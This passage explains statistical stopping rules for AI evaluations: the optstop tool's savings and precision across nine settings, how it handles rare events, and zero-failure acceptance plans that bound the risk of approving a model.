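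*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a program from the UK AI Security Institute that applies such a stopping rule to single questions and to groups of questions. It uses a 97% interval by default, and the target width in the experiments was 5 points. Pilditch tested nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, and each question was run ten times. The program would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and its scores differed from those of the full test by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

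Running each question once instead of ten times saves 90% of the runs, more than the 59% to 84% that optstop saved on right-or-wrong questions, though optstop's results were more precise. Optstop also can't have reached its target interval width in every setting. On GPQA, where GPT-4o scored about 50%, it used at most 41% of 1,980 runs. Even if these 812 runs had been independent, the interval would have been nearly 8 points wide. The test probably ended under optstop's second rule, which applies when the interval has almost stopped narrowing.

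Rare events need more caution, because a long series of identical results produces a narrow interval before the first exception appears. When the measured score is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width. Scores in all nine settings were above 1%, so they didn't test this feature, which Pilditch checked separately. The feature doesn't apply to scores near 100%. If the support assistant's testers score a pass as 1, a cell with a pass rate of 99.5% gets no extra caution. Scoring a failure as 1 instead fixes this, because the cell's score becomes 0.5%.

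An evaluation can also aim to limit the chance of accepting a model whose risk is too high, as *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes. A plan that accepts a cell only if all 59 instances pass does this for a failure rate of 5%. The testers may stop at the first failure, because the cell can no longer pass. Accepting a cell after 30 passes would break the guarantee, since a cell with a failure rate of 5% passes 30 in a row 21% of the time. Stopping at the first failure does, however, give a poor estimate of the failure rate. If the third instance fails, the estimate is 33%, even if the true rate is 5%.
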